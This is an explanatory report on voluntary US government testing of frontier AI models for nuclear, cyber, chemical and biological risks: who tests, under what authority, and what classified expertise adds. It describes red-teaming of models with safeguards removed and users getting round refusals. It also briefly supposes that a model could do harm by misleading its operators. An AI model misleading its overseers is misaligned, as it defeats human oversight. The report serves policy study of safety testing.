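# Classified national-security expertise as a reason for AI developers to cooperate with governments

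## What do developers and security agencies exchange?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, voluntarily let United States government agencies examine some of those models before releasing them publicly. The agencies bring knowledge about weapons, intelligence and cyber operations that a company cannot lawfully or easily get itself. The arrangement began in 2024, and by May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all joined.

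Much of this knowledge is classified, meaning the government restricts it by law or order to people who have a security clearance and a need to know it. A clearance is an official finding, after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a certain level. If an AI company's engineers worry that a model could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, they cannot look up the right answers and compare them with what the model wrote, so somebody with a clearance has to read the output.

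Most dealings with developers go through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI negotiates the testing agreements and runs evaluations, and the Commerce Department has told it to coordinate that work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, and its NIST page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change is consistent with a White House order of 29 September, described in Dickey's *AI by any other name*, that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Most official and company publications about the current agreements still use the name CAISI.

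Two other agencies hold the most relevant secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, is responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. Since June 2026, its director has also decided which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special attention.

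### How a test works

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, released on 5 May 2026, gives the fullest official description of the exchange. A developer gives CAISI access to a model to evaluate before its release, which is called pre-deployment testing. Developers frequently hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses every question about weapons, the tester can learn how good its refusals are but very little about what it knows. The tester needs to find out what it knows because users sometimes find ways round refusals.

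Specialists from other agencies may then join in, and the agreements allow for work in classified facilities. Part of the work is red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output or behaviour to find its weaknesses. The evaluators give their feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of agencies that CAISI convenes. NIST did not say how much of this feedback reaches the developer, but it said the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to fix. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

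Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* describes the earliest public case of classified testing. NNSA specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use, and believed that no frontier model had been in a top secret environment before. The pilot went on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled months earlier, so the specialists were partly testing a product already in circulation. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

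Both parties described the deal in nearly the same words. Anthropic's national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, told Axios that the government has "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national security risks, and NNSA's Wendin Smith called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for the work. These press statements come from organisations that both wanted the project to look worthwhile. They are decent evidence of what the parties thought they were exchanging, but weaker evidence of why Anthropic agreed.

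The agencies benefit too. NIST says its agreements are partly meant to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and where international competition stands. Some agencies also want to use the models in their own operations. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government systems, or using a model to probe the security of classified networks. These uses are different from checking whether a model is safe to release, but the NSA is involved in both, so a developer negotiating over a test may be talking to a future customer.

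### Why the government needs something to offer

CAISI cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased model. The newer cyber testing under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is also voluntary, and the order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. One part of the scheme is compulsory in a sense, because the NSA can decide without the developer's consent that a model's cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense (2026), observed that a company cannot contest the benchmark or the label but can still decline to provide access.

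A company also has reasons to decline. An unreleased model is among the most valuable things it owns, and any outsider with access could leak it. A test that finds a problem may also delay the launch. The June order provides for confidentiality, protection against insiders and protection of intellectual property, which suggests that developers worry about these risks.

So the agencies need an inducement, which is a benefit offered to obtain voluntary cooperation, as distinct from a legal duty or a threat. The US government has also threatened AI companies. Defense One reported that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax its limits on some military uses of its models. That dispute was about using models rather than testing them, but other developers almost certainly know about it, so their cooperation may be somewhat less voluntary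 than it appears.

Access to a model is also different from leverage over its developer, which is the ability to get the developer to do something it would not otherwise do, such as delay or change a release. The government would have access but no leverage if a company let the agencies test everything and then released the model as planned, regardless of their findings.

Political scientists Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, use the term orchestration for cases where a public body that cannot give orders enlists another organisation, the intermediary, in a goal they share. The public body offers material support, or informational and political support such as guidance and endorsement. In delegation, by contrast, it grants authority and can take it back. An orchestrator can attach conditions to its support, which brings "modest leverage", but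 it cannot coerce an intermediary that loses interest. Abbott and colleagues argue that weak governments often have little alternative. They also warn that support can backfire. European governments helped their domestic banks grow into national champions, the banks came to depend less on their home markets, and in the early 2010s many of the large ones lobbied to move supervision to the European level. The theory fits AI testing well where a developer already wants to keep weapon-makers away from its model and needs help doing it, but less well where agencies want to change the developer's own plans, because the company is then the target of the policy as well as the intermediary. Abbott and colleagues also see the main weakness of orchestration as intermediaries that are willing but not capable, whereas the doubt about a frontier developer is whether it is willing.

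### What "access to expertise" can mean

The phrase covers at least four arrangements:

- Government experts test the model themselves.
- Government experts interpret results, for instance by telling a company whether an alarming answer is really dangerous.
- An agency releases a sanitised product, meaning a tool or document that draws on its knowledge without exposing secrets.
- The government clears some of the company's own staff to see the secrets.

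Testing by government experts is by far the best-documented form of exchange. NNSA tested Claude this way, and CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are also tests of this kind. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises among the taskforce's tasks when it started in November 2024.

Interpretation is harder to observe than testing because it happens in meetings and private reports, but it may be more valuable to the company. If a model writes several confident-sounding pages about a weapon, the company's staff may be unable to tell whether the text is correct or whether it omits the step that makes the weapon difficult to build. A specialist with a clearance can tell them which answers matter without explaining why. NIST confirms that evaluators give feedback regularly, but it has published no example. Under the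 June 2026 order, agencies share their cyber assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could provide its model and receive little feedback.

Few sanitised products exist. One is a nuclear classifier, an automated system that labels content as concerning or benign, which NNSA and Anthropic developed together in 2025. Another possible case is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale's Max Fenkell said that his company knew how to build good evaluations, while the government brought expertise on risks and the power to convene people. Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models answered roughly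 half correctly, and they usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. FedScoop mentions expert curators and PhD-level reviewers but no classified input, so the government may have shaped DualChem more through its priorities than through classified information. Scale withholds the question data because a model that has seen a test in advance will do too well on it.

CAISI's published evaluations might also count as sanitised products, though the ones that got attention were of Chinese models such as DeepSeek. CAISI may also publish fewer of them in future. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks them to allow publication of the research where possible.

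There is little public information about security clearances for AI company staff. The government routinely grants clearances to employees of defence contractors, so a process already exists, but NIST's announcements about the taskforce and the 2026 agreements do not mention them, nor does the June 2026 order. These omissions are weak evidence, because companies and agencies have little reason to advertise who holds a clearance, and somebody presumably needed one to get Claude running in a top secret environment. Still, as far as outsiders can tell, developers mostly receive conclusions and occasionally a tool, while the government keeps the underlying knowledge.

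### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- April 2024: NNSA begins red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- 20 November 2024: The institute announces the TRAINS Taskforce.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the institute as CAISI.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; those with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
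- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up classified testing of models' cyber abilities.
- 3 August 2026: The White House says that it has finalised the voluntary framework for this testing, but does not disclose the document or the metrics, as reported by Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- 28 October 2026: Scale AI publishes DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI.

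### Two open questions

The exchange may give the government lasting leverage. If developers receive conclusions rather than knowledge, they have to come back with each new model, and the agency can start to ask for things. But a company might take the help it needs and then lose interest, as the European banks did. NIST's description of the agreements includes nothing that would let CAISI delay a release. Outsiders have trouble checking what the government asks for in the newer cyber programme, since the framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

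The other question is which risks a testing body is authorised or expected to examine. If developers cooperate because of the agencies' classified expertise, testing may end up covering only the dangers that those agencies already understand. The taskforce's founding list covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and the June 2026 order deals only with cyber abilities. But a model could also do harm in ways that no agency has secrets about, for example by misleading the people who operate it.

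## What do the agencies know that developers cannot find out alone?

The answer varies greatly by field. For nuclear weapons, the law keeps the crucial facts inside the government, so even a company with many physicists would have no safe way to check what its model wrote. For finding flaws in software, the AI companies themselves may be among the best testers in the world. Biology and chemistry are closer to software than to nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant science is public, and specialists outside government can write and grade the tests.

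### How nuclear information becomes secret

Nuclear weapons information is secret from the start and stays secret until an official releases it, whereas ordinary information is public until an official classifies it. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the legal definition of this secret category, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Restricted Data covers all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that the government has removed from the category. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to keep reviewing what they can publish without undue risk.

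Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The media lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that this is unusual because the government doesn't have to show that anybody ever classified the information or that it leaked. The information only has to meet the definition, and the publisher has to have the knowledge that the statute specifies. The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson add in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the rule also covers people who work out the information for themselves. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work.

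The Energy Department's rules are narrower than the definition, which would cover a good deal of ordinary physics if read literally. The rules appear in *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. New information counts as Restricted Data (RD) only if its release would also pose an undue risk to defence and security. The director of the department's Office of Classification weighs whether the information would help an adversary or a terrorist, whether knowledgeable people already know it, and whether the public would benefit from having it. A director who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy cannot classify the information.

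The same rules list what is presumed public and what is presumed secret, which is a rough guide to what a company can test without help. The public list includes basic physics, chemistry and biology, most civilian reactor technology, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material. The secret list includes detailed weapon designs, the critical steps in producing nuclear material, and how materials behave under the conditions of a nuclear explosion. A developer can therefore test alone whether its model is good at nuclear physics, but not whether the model has also worked out the details that a weapons designer would need.

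Another rule covers information that private people generate without a government contract, which probably includes an AI company's own notes. The Energy Department can classify it, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make that decision, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. It is hard to see why this decision is needed if the information is "born secret", meaning restricted from the moment somebody creates it. If the restriction starts only with the decision, companies have more freedom than that doctrine suggests. A cautious company lawyer would assume that the information is restricted from the start, mainly because of what happened to a magazine in 1979.

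### The Progressive case

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, collected public material, and wrote an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. It argued that it could restrict even public information if someone combined the pieces into something dangerous. The physicist Hans Bethe said in an affidavit that the article described concepts that did not appear in the public literature. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material.

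Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in March 1979 and blocked the article. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industrial base and a team of scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which facts mattered and asking the right questions, even when the facts were public.

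In June the magazine asked the judge to lift the ban, arguing that the key concepts were already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports containing them, which had sat for years on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, and newspapers had since printed some of the ideas. Judge Warren refused in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that the newspaper articles were too vague and speculative to count.

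Both opinions come from one trial judge at a preliminary stage. The case became moot and ended without a definitive ruling, according to *Born secret* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and Zhang and Henderson accept that Warren's decision does not bind other courts. The decision is still the closest thing to a precedent for a language model, because a model can pull public material together roughly as Morland did, and can do it in seconds for anybody who asks.

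### Why a company cannot write its own answer key

A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone design a nuclear weapon needs a set of questions and an answer key. The most important answers would be Restricted Data, which the company's staff can't see without a clearance. Staff could try to derive the answers from textbooks, but any correct answers they derived would still fall within the statutory definition of Restricted Data.

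Writing the key may not in itself be a crime. As Zhang and Henderson describe the Act, the offences require intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that somebody will use the data to injure it. A company that wrote a key for safety purposes and locked it away would have a decent defence. But a test is only useful if engineers and contractors can run it, and every copy they share is a communication. Warren treated "reason to believe" as more or less proven once he had decided the information was harmful. So "cannot lawfully write its own answer key" slightly overstates the law, but no sensible company would try to use a key without the government's agreement.

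The company can't easily pay an insider to check the model's answers either. The eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data* forbids people with access to these secrets from confirming or expanding on the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because a comment could show readers which version is right. A model's unpublished answer isn't exactly open literature, but it comes very close if the model assembled it from public sources. Leaks don't help, because they don't automatically declassify anything. Outsiders like Phillips can therefore make some progress with public information, but they can't get confirmation that they are right. The people who can give it mostly work for NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories, which is why NNSA's own staff had to red-team Claude.

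Computers authorised to process classified nuclear data are also scarce. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that it described as the first with enterprise authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data. Even if a company obtained an official answer key, it could not simply load it onto its usual servers.

The developer may also face legal risk from the model itself. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model which gives out weapon instructions may be communicating Restricted Data, and that the Energy Secretary could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the weights themselves might be "born secret". They think there is a "high chance" of liability even if the model only combined public sources, which seems overconfident given how little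 case law exists. On their argument, companies that publicly warn about nuclear risks from their models also make it easier to show that they had reason to believe harm would follow.

### How much the nuclear secrets matter

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that evaluating the risk is "challenging for a private company acting alone". *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the industry's joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls the secrecy a "significant barrier" for AI developers. Without realistic information about threats and weak points, developers struggle to work out how harm would occur, design tests for it, and decide what score should count as dangerous.

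The same update, however, plays down the importance of weapon design. Experts at workshops the forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation thought the worst realistic outcomes were theft of nuclear material and sabotage of a nuclear facility. They thought a malicious group's main obstacle is getting the material, rather than learning how a weapon works. The forum therefore proposes to study the security of civilian sites, which it says avoids the need for highly classified information. This only partly works, because the update also says that much of the information about site security is sensitive or classified. Still, these findings suggest that the government's knowledge is most exclusive in a field where physical barriers already provide much of the protection.

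Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and goes further. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater", because a model that never had access to nuclear secrets can't reveal any. She is right that a model can't reproduce a document it had no access to. But Morland had no classified documents either, and Warren found concepts in his article that were missing from the public record. The forum's experts also listed combining scattered public information among the capabilities that worried them. Only someone with a clearance could tell with any confidence whether a model had reconstructed a secret.

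Anthropic's recent system cards, which describe its tests of each model, contain less about nuclear risk than earlier ones did. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The weapons chapter in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview covers only chemical and biological risks, and the July card for Claude Opus 5 has no nuclear chapter in its table of contents. The April card was the first under a rewritten safety policy, so the change may only reflect new categories. NNSA may also be testing these models without anybody publishing the results. The 2026 cards contain much more about Claude's knowledge of virology than about its knowledge of nuclear weapons.

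### Cyber operations

AI developers don't need classified information to tell whether a hacking attempt worked. If a model's output describes a flaw in a web browser, the developer can test the attack on its own copy of the browser. The software is on sale or free to download, descriptions of past flaws are public, and many skilled security researchers work outside government.

Developers have used this freedom to test extensively. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Based on its own findings, it decided to give the model only to a small number of partners, mainly for defensive use. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists five tests of hacking ability, including one based on a version of the Firefox browser.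 These were precise enough to show that Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but was well behind the earlier Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic later ranked Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model yet in cyber, based on internal tests.

In September 2026, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI assessed it against the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day attacks on many well-defended real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. A company can measure most of the first condition itself. The second is harder because the company has to decide what a well-defended target looks like, and it has no right to attack real ones, such as power grids, to find out.

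From its intelligence and defensive work, the NSA should know which tools hostile states use, how those states operate once inside a network, and which defences stop them. It may also know that someone is already using a flaw that a model has just discovered. An AI developer can see that its model has a new capability, but has to guess how much difference it would make to an attacker who already has a government's resources.

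Anthropic lets Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but blocks it from searching compiled programs, because it believes that attackers do the latter more often. An intelligence agency is better placed than Anthropic to check this belief about attackers' habits.

Developers can get some of this help elsewhere. Commercial security firms investigate break-ins and publish much of what they learn. Anthropic also had the UK government's AI Security Institute test Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The NSA is not the only outside tester, though it probably has the widest view of what hostile states are doing.

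### Biology and chemistry

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data. Officials can classify particular government information in these fields, but a scientist who works something out from published papers does not create a secret. In the Progressive case, the Federation of American Scientists warned that recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might one day produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish. But Congress has never extended the Atomic Energy Act's approach to biology, and AI companies can hire biologists to write dangerous questions and mark the answers.

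The biosecurity group SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the research company Signature Science helped Anthropic develop long virology tasks. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety also made a multiple-choice virology test that includes images. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 0.59 on it, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics provided roughly the private equivalent of classified test answers. In one test, the model receives RNA sequences with their laboratory measurements, predicts the measurements for other sequences, and then designs better ones. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Dyno had also given the same problem to 57 skilled people since 2018, which let Anthropic compare the model with human specialists. A private company can build a test like this in biology from its own experiments,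 but only the government could offer one for nuclear weapons.

Anthropic also ran an uplift trial for Mythos Preview in April, to measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. Biology PhD graduates worked on the same scenarios that outside experts had used to probe the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could save even experts substantial time, but that its strategic judgement was too weak to make developing a novel weapon much easier for people who could not already do it.

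The limits that Anthropic reports in its biology testing have little to do with secrecy, so a security clearance would not fix them. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the short automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to run a harmless protein-design project that called for 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, where it got stuck checking its own work. The automated tests did not reveal this large difference between the models. Anthropic had reported a related problem in April, when it said Mythos Preview was scoring so high on many of its most objective tests that the company had to rely more on subjective judgement.

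Chemistry has received much less attention. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons on Opus 5, and all five tests in its chemical and biological summary are about biology. For chemistry, it relies on monitoring and on classifiers that block the most clearly dangerous content. This seems to be a choice about priorities, since the company held back from expensive testing of a model it considered less capable than Mythos 5. Outside chemists can write tests, as Scale AI's DualChem shows. But the government may have chosen chemistry because officials saw a gap that nobody in the private sector was filling.

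Classified work in biology was supposed to add information about threats. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) describes the Biden administration's plan. The Commerce Department would handle voluntary unclassified testing, including for biological risks. The Department of Homeland Security would supply "expertise, threat and risk information" and help judge whether proposed tests were feasible and interpret the results. The Energy Department would start a pilot programme for classified biological tests by the summer of 2025.

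The plan also called for safeguards so that nobody would mistake these tests for the development of offensive weapons. If a state secretly studies how well an AI system can help make a pathogen, other states may suspect that it wants the pathogen. Private evaluators probably arouse less suspicion, which is a small advantage of leaving much of this work to them.

### Threat intelligence

Every test of a dangerous capability depends on an assumption about who would use it. In Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, the assumed user is someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. In its higher threshold, as the July card words it, the assumed user is a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. These are reasonable guesses, but a company has no good way to find out whether any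 such team exists, what it has tried, or where it got stuck.

Intelligence agencies sometimes know what a group trying to build a weapon can already do and where it is stuck. They learn this from intercepted messages and informants, and keep it secret largely because publishing it would reveal how they found out. It matters in all the other fields, because the danger a model adds depends on what the group lacks. If a group has plenty of expertise but can't obtain materials, a model that explains the science adds little. If it has a laboratory but keeps failing at one step, a model that helps with that step could add a great deal, even if the model's overall test scores are unremarkable.

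Developers also have one kind of intelligence that the agencies lack, because they can see what people ask their models. Anthropic does its own threat intelligence work, and when it collaborated with NNSA, it had to protect its users' data just as NNSA had to protect its secrets. A company can spot a suspicious series of questions about pathogens, while an agency may know that the person asking them has already tried to buy equipment.

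Agencies can share some of what they know without revealing secrets. The Frontier Model Forum believes that nuclear security experts can describe credible threats to developers while leaving out the sensitive details. Developers still have to take these descriptions largely on trust, since they can't see the underlying evidence.

Ranked by how exclusive the government's knowledge is, the fields come out roughly as follows, though the last two could easily change places.

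| Rank | Field | Government's exclusivity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear weapons | Very high | The law can restrict correct answers whoever works them out, and insiders may not confirm them. |
| 2 | Threat intelligence | High | Agencies learn about attackers by secret means, while a developer mostly sees its own users. |
| 3 | Cyber operations | Moderate | Developers can find and prove software flaws themselves, but the NSA knows more about hostile states and real operations. |
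| 4 | Chemical weapons | Fairly low | Outside chemists can write the tests, though developers have published few of them. |
| 5 | Biological weapons | Low | Several private groups already run demanding tests, and secrecy adds mainly information about threats. |

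## How does the TRAINS Taskforce pool the agencies' expertise?

No single agency that holds secrets useful to AI developers could test a model for every danger. NNSA and the national laboratories know about nuclear weapons, and the NSA knows how hostile states break into networks, but neither group knows much about the other's field. In October 2024 President Biden divided the testing among several agencies. A month later the Commerce Department's AI institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce so that the agencies' specialists could work on the testing together.

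### How President Biden divided the testing

In section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, Biden made the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, the government's main contact for AI developers. He also told it to lead voluntary unclassified testing of models before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, meaning what a model can do without a person directing it.

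The NSA's AI Security Center would run classified tests of whether a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, would handle all nuclear and radiological testing, including the unclassified tests. This exception makes sense because, under the law on Restricted Data, an institute employee writing nuclear questions from public sources could arrive at restricted information by accident as easily as a company engineer could.

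NNSA had more to build than the other agencies. It needed facilities that could run tests using Restricted Data and classified threat information, along with automated tests and an interface for human red-teamers. It also needed technical and legal arrangements for moving a company's model into those facilities quickly and securely. Its specialists would test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, extra training that can bring out abilities the delivered version doesn't show.

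Responsibility for chemical and biological weapons was less clear. Biden split the work among the Department of Homeland Security, the institute and the Energy Department, though *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes Homeland Security as responsible for these threats. Perhaps he gave no single agency the whole subject because none has the near-monopoly on knowledge that NNSA has in its own field.

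Biden set the deadlines in days from 24 October 2024, which gives these dates:

| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Develop the ability to run rapid classified cyber tests |
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | Energy Department, through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid nuclear and radiological tests |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release, if companies cooperate, and issue guidance for developers |
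| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan future classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Each send the President a first annual report on test findings |
| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | Energy Department | Start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

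Biden left office in January 2025, before any of these deadlines, so his successor's officials had to decide how seriously to take them. The annual reports were for the President and other agencies rather than the public, so outsiders can't easily tell which deadlines the agencies met.

Every agency that tested an AI system had to share its findings with the institute within 30 days of finishing. NNSA also had 30 days to complete its initial evaluation after receiving a model at the right classification level, so a nuclear finding could take 60 days to reach the institute. A company unwilling to wait might have released the model by then.

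The sharing rule also exempted classified and controlled information, so the institute was least sure of receiving the most secret results, the ones it could not produce itself.

### Does the memorandum still stand?

In June 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), accuses the old memorandum of imposing "ideological mandates" and encouraging dependence on single vendors, but doesn't criticise the testing.

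Trump's memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work. Unlike Biden's, it is not addressed to the Commerce Department. The published text does not divide up pre-release testing, and it drops the requirement that the NSA and the Energy Department send their results to CAISI within 30 days. It calls for a classified annex and new guidance, which may contain something similar.

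Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published after the change, cites two people familiar with CAISI who said that its testing and research continued as before. CAISI's agreements with developers depend on the companies' consent and the Commerce Secretary's directions, and Trump's memorandum does not cancel either of these.

The taskforce's position is more awkward, because NIST presented it in 2024 as a way of carrying out Biden's memorandum. It can probably continue without a memorandum, since agencies don't need a presidential order to send specialists to a joint group. But an agency that lost interest could now withdraw more easily.

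### Who belongs to the taskforce

The institute announced TRAINS on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. The Defense Department joined through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA. The Department of Homeland Security joined through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Energy Department, ten of its national laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's main medical research agency, also joined.

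The Energy Department's copy of NIST's announcement lists the laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and engineer the country's nuclear weapons. Most of the others are better known for civilian science, energy research or work with nuclear materials, so the laboratories' expertise extends well beyond weapons design.

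They also bring expertise in AI. The Pacific Northwest laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI. Baweja told PNNL (2024), the laboratory's own news service, that they could help determine whether models posed risks to the public or could be used for harm. Judging by these job descriptions, neither is a weapons specialist. They may know which colleagues to ask, but a laboratory's seat on the taskforce doesn't mean the experts who do its most secret work examine every model.

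When the taskforce began, Trump had just won the presidential election and wanted to repeal the Biden executive order behind the institute. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported doubts about whether the institute would last. It survived as CAISI and kept the taskforce going. In an update to its original announcement, dated 4 May 2026, NIST said that TRAINS had continued to expand and included participants from more than ten agencies.

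How much the taskforce has grown depends on how NIST counts. The headline of the 2024 announcement listed six organisations: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. It counted the NSA separately, although the NSA is part of the Defense Department. If NIST still counts this way, the number of organisations has nearly doubled, but the update doesn't name the newcomers or give the number of people each agency sends.

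### What the members do together

NIST tasked the members with developing new evaluation methods and benchmarks, and with working together to assess national security risks and red-team models. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or exercises for comparing models. The announcement's list of fields runs from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities and ends with "and more". It does not name system autonomy, which Biden had assigned to the institute a month earlier.

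Shared methods matter because the agencies have different professional traditions. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, for example, defines red-teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation, which is broader than attacking a model to find its weaknesses. CISA treats it as part of the testing that engineers have done on ordinary software for more than four decades, and advises AI evaluators to build on existing methods. A nuclear laboratory may work quite differently. If two agencies give a model the same grade but mean different things by it, nobody can combine their results.

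Suppose that a model with its safeguards removed gives instructions for making a toxic chemical. CAISI's staff can measure how often it does so and how easily a user could get the same instructions from the version with safeguards. A chemist from a national laboratory can judge whether the instructions would work, and Homeland Security may know whether any group has tried that method. The agencies would need to combine their knowledge to distinguish a frequent answer that doesn't work from a rare one that supplies what a known group is missing, which would be much more worrying.

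According to NIST's announcement, each member will "lend" its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. The members contribute people and equipment to a shared job, but the announcement doesn't require them to pool their secrets.

### What the companies signed

The first agreements with developers predate both the taskforce and Biden's memorandum. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their release, and would work with the companies on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding.

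The government technology site MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST attributes the changes to directives from the Commerce Secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, which Trump released in July 2025. NIST published only summaries of the agreements, so the wording of the two announcements is the best available evidence of what changed.

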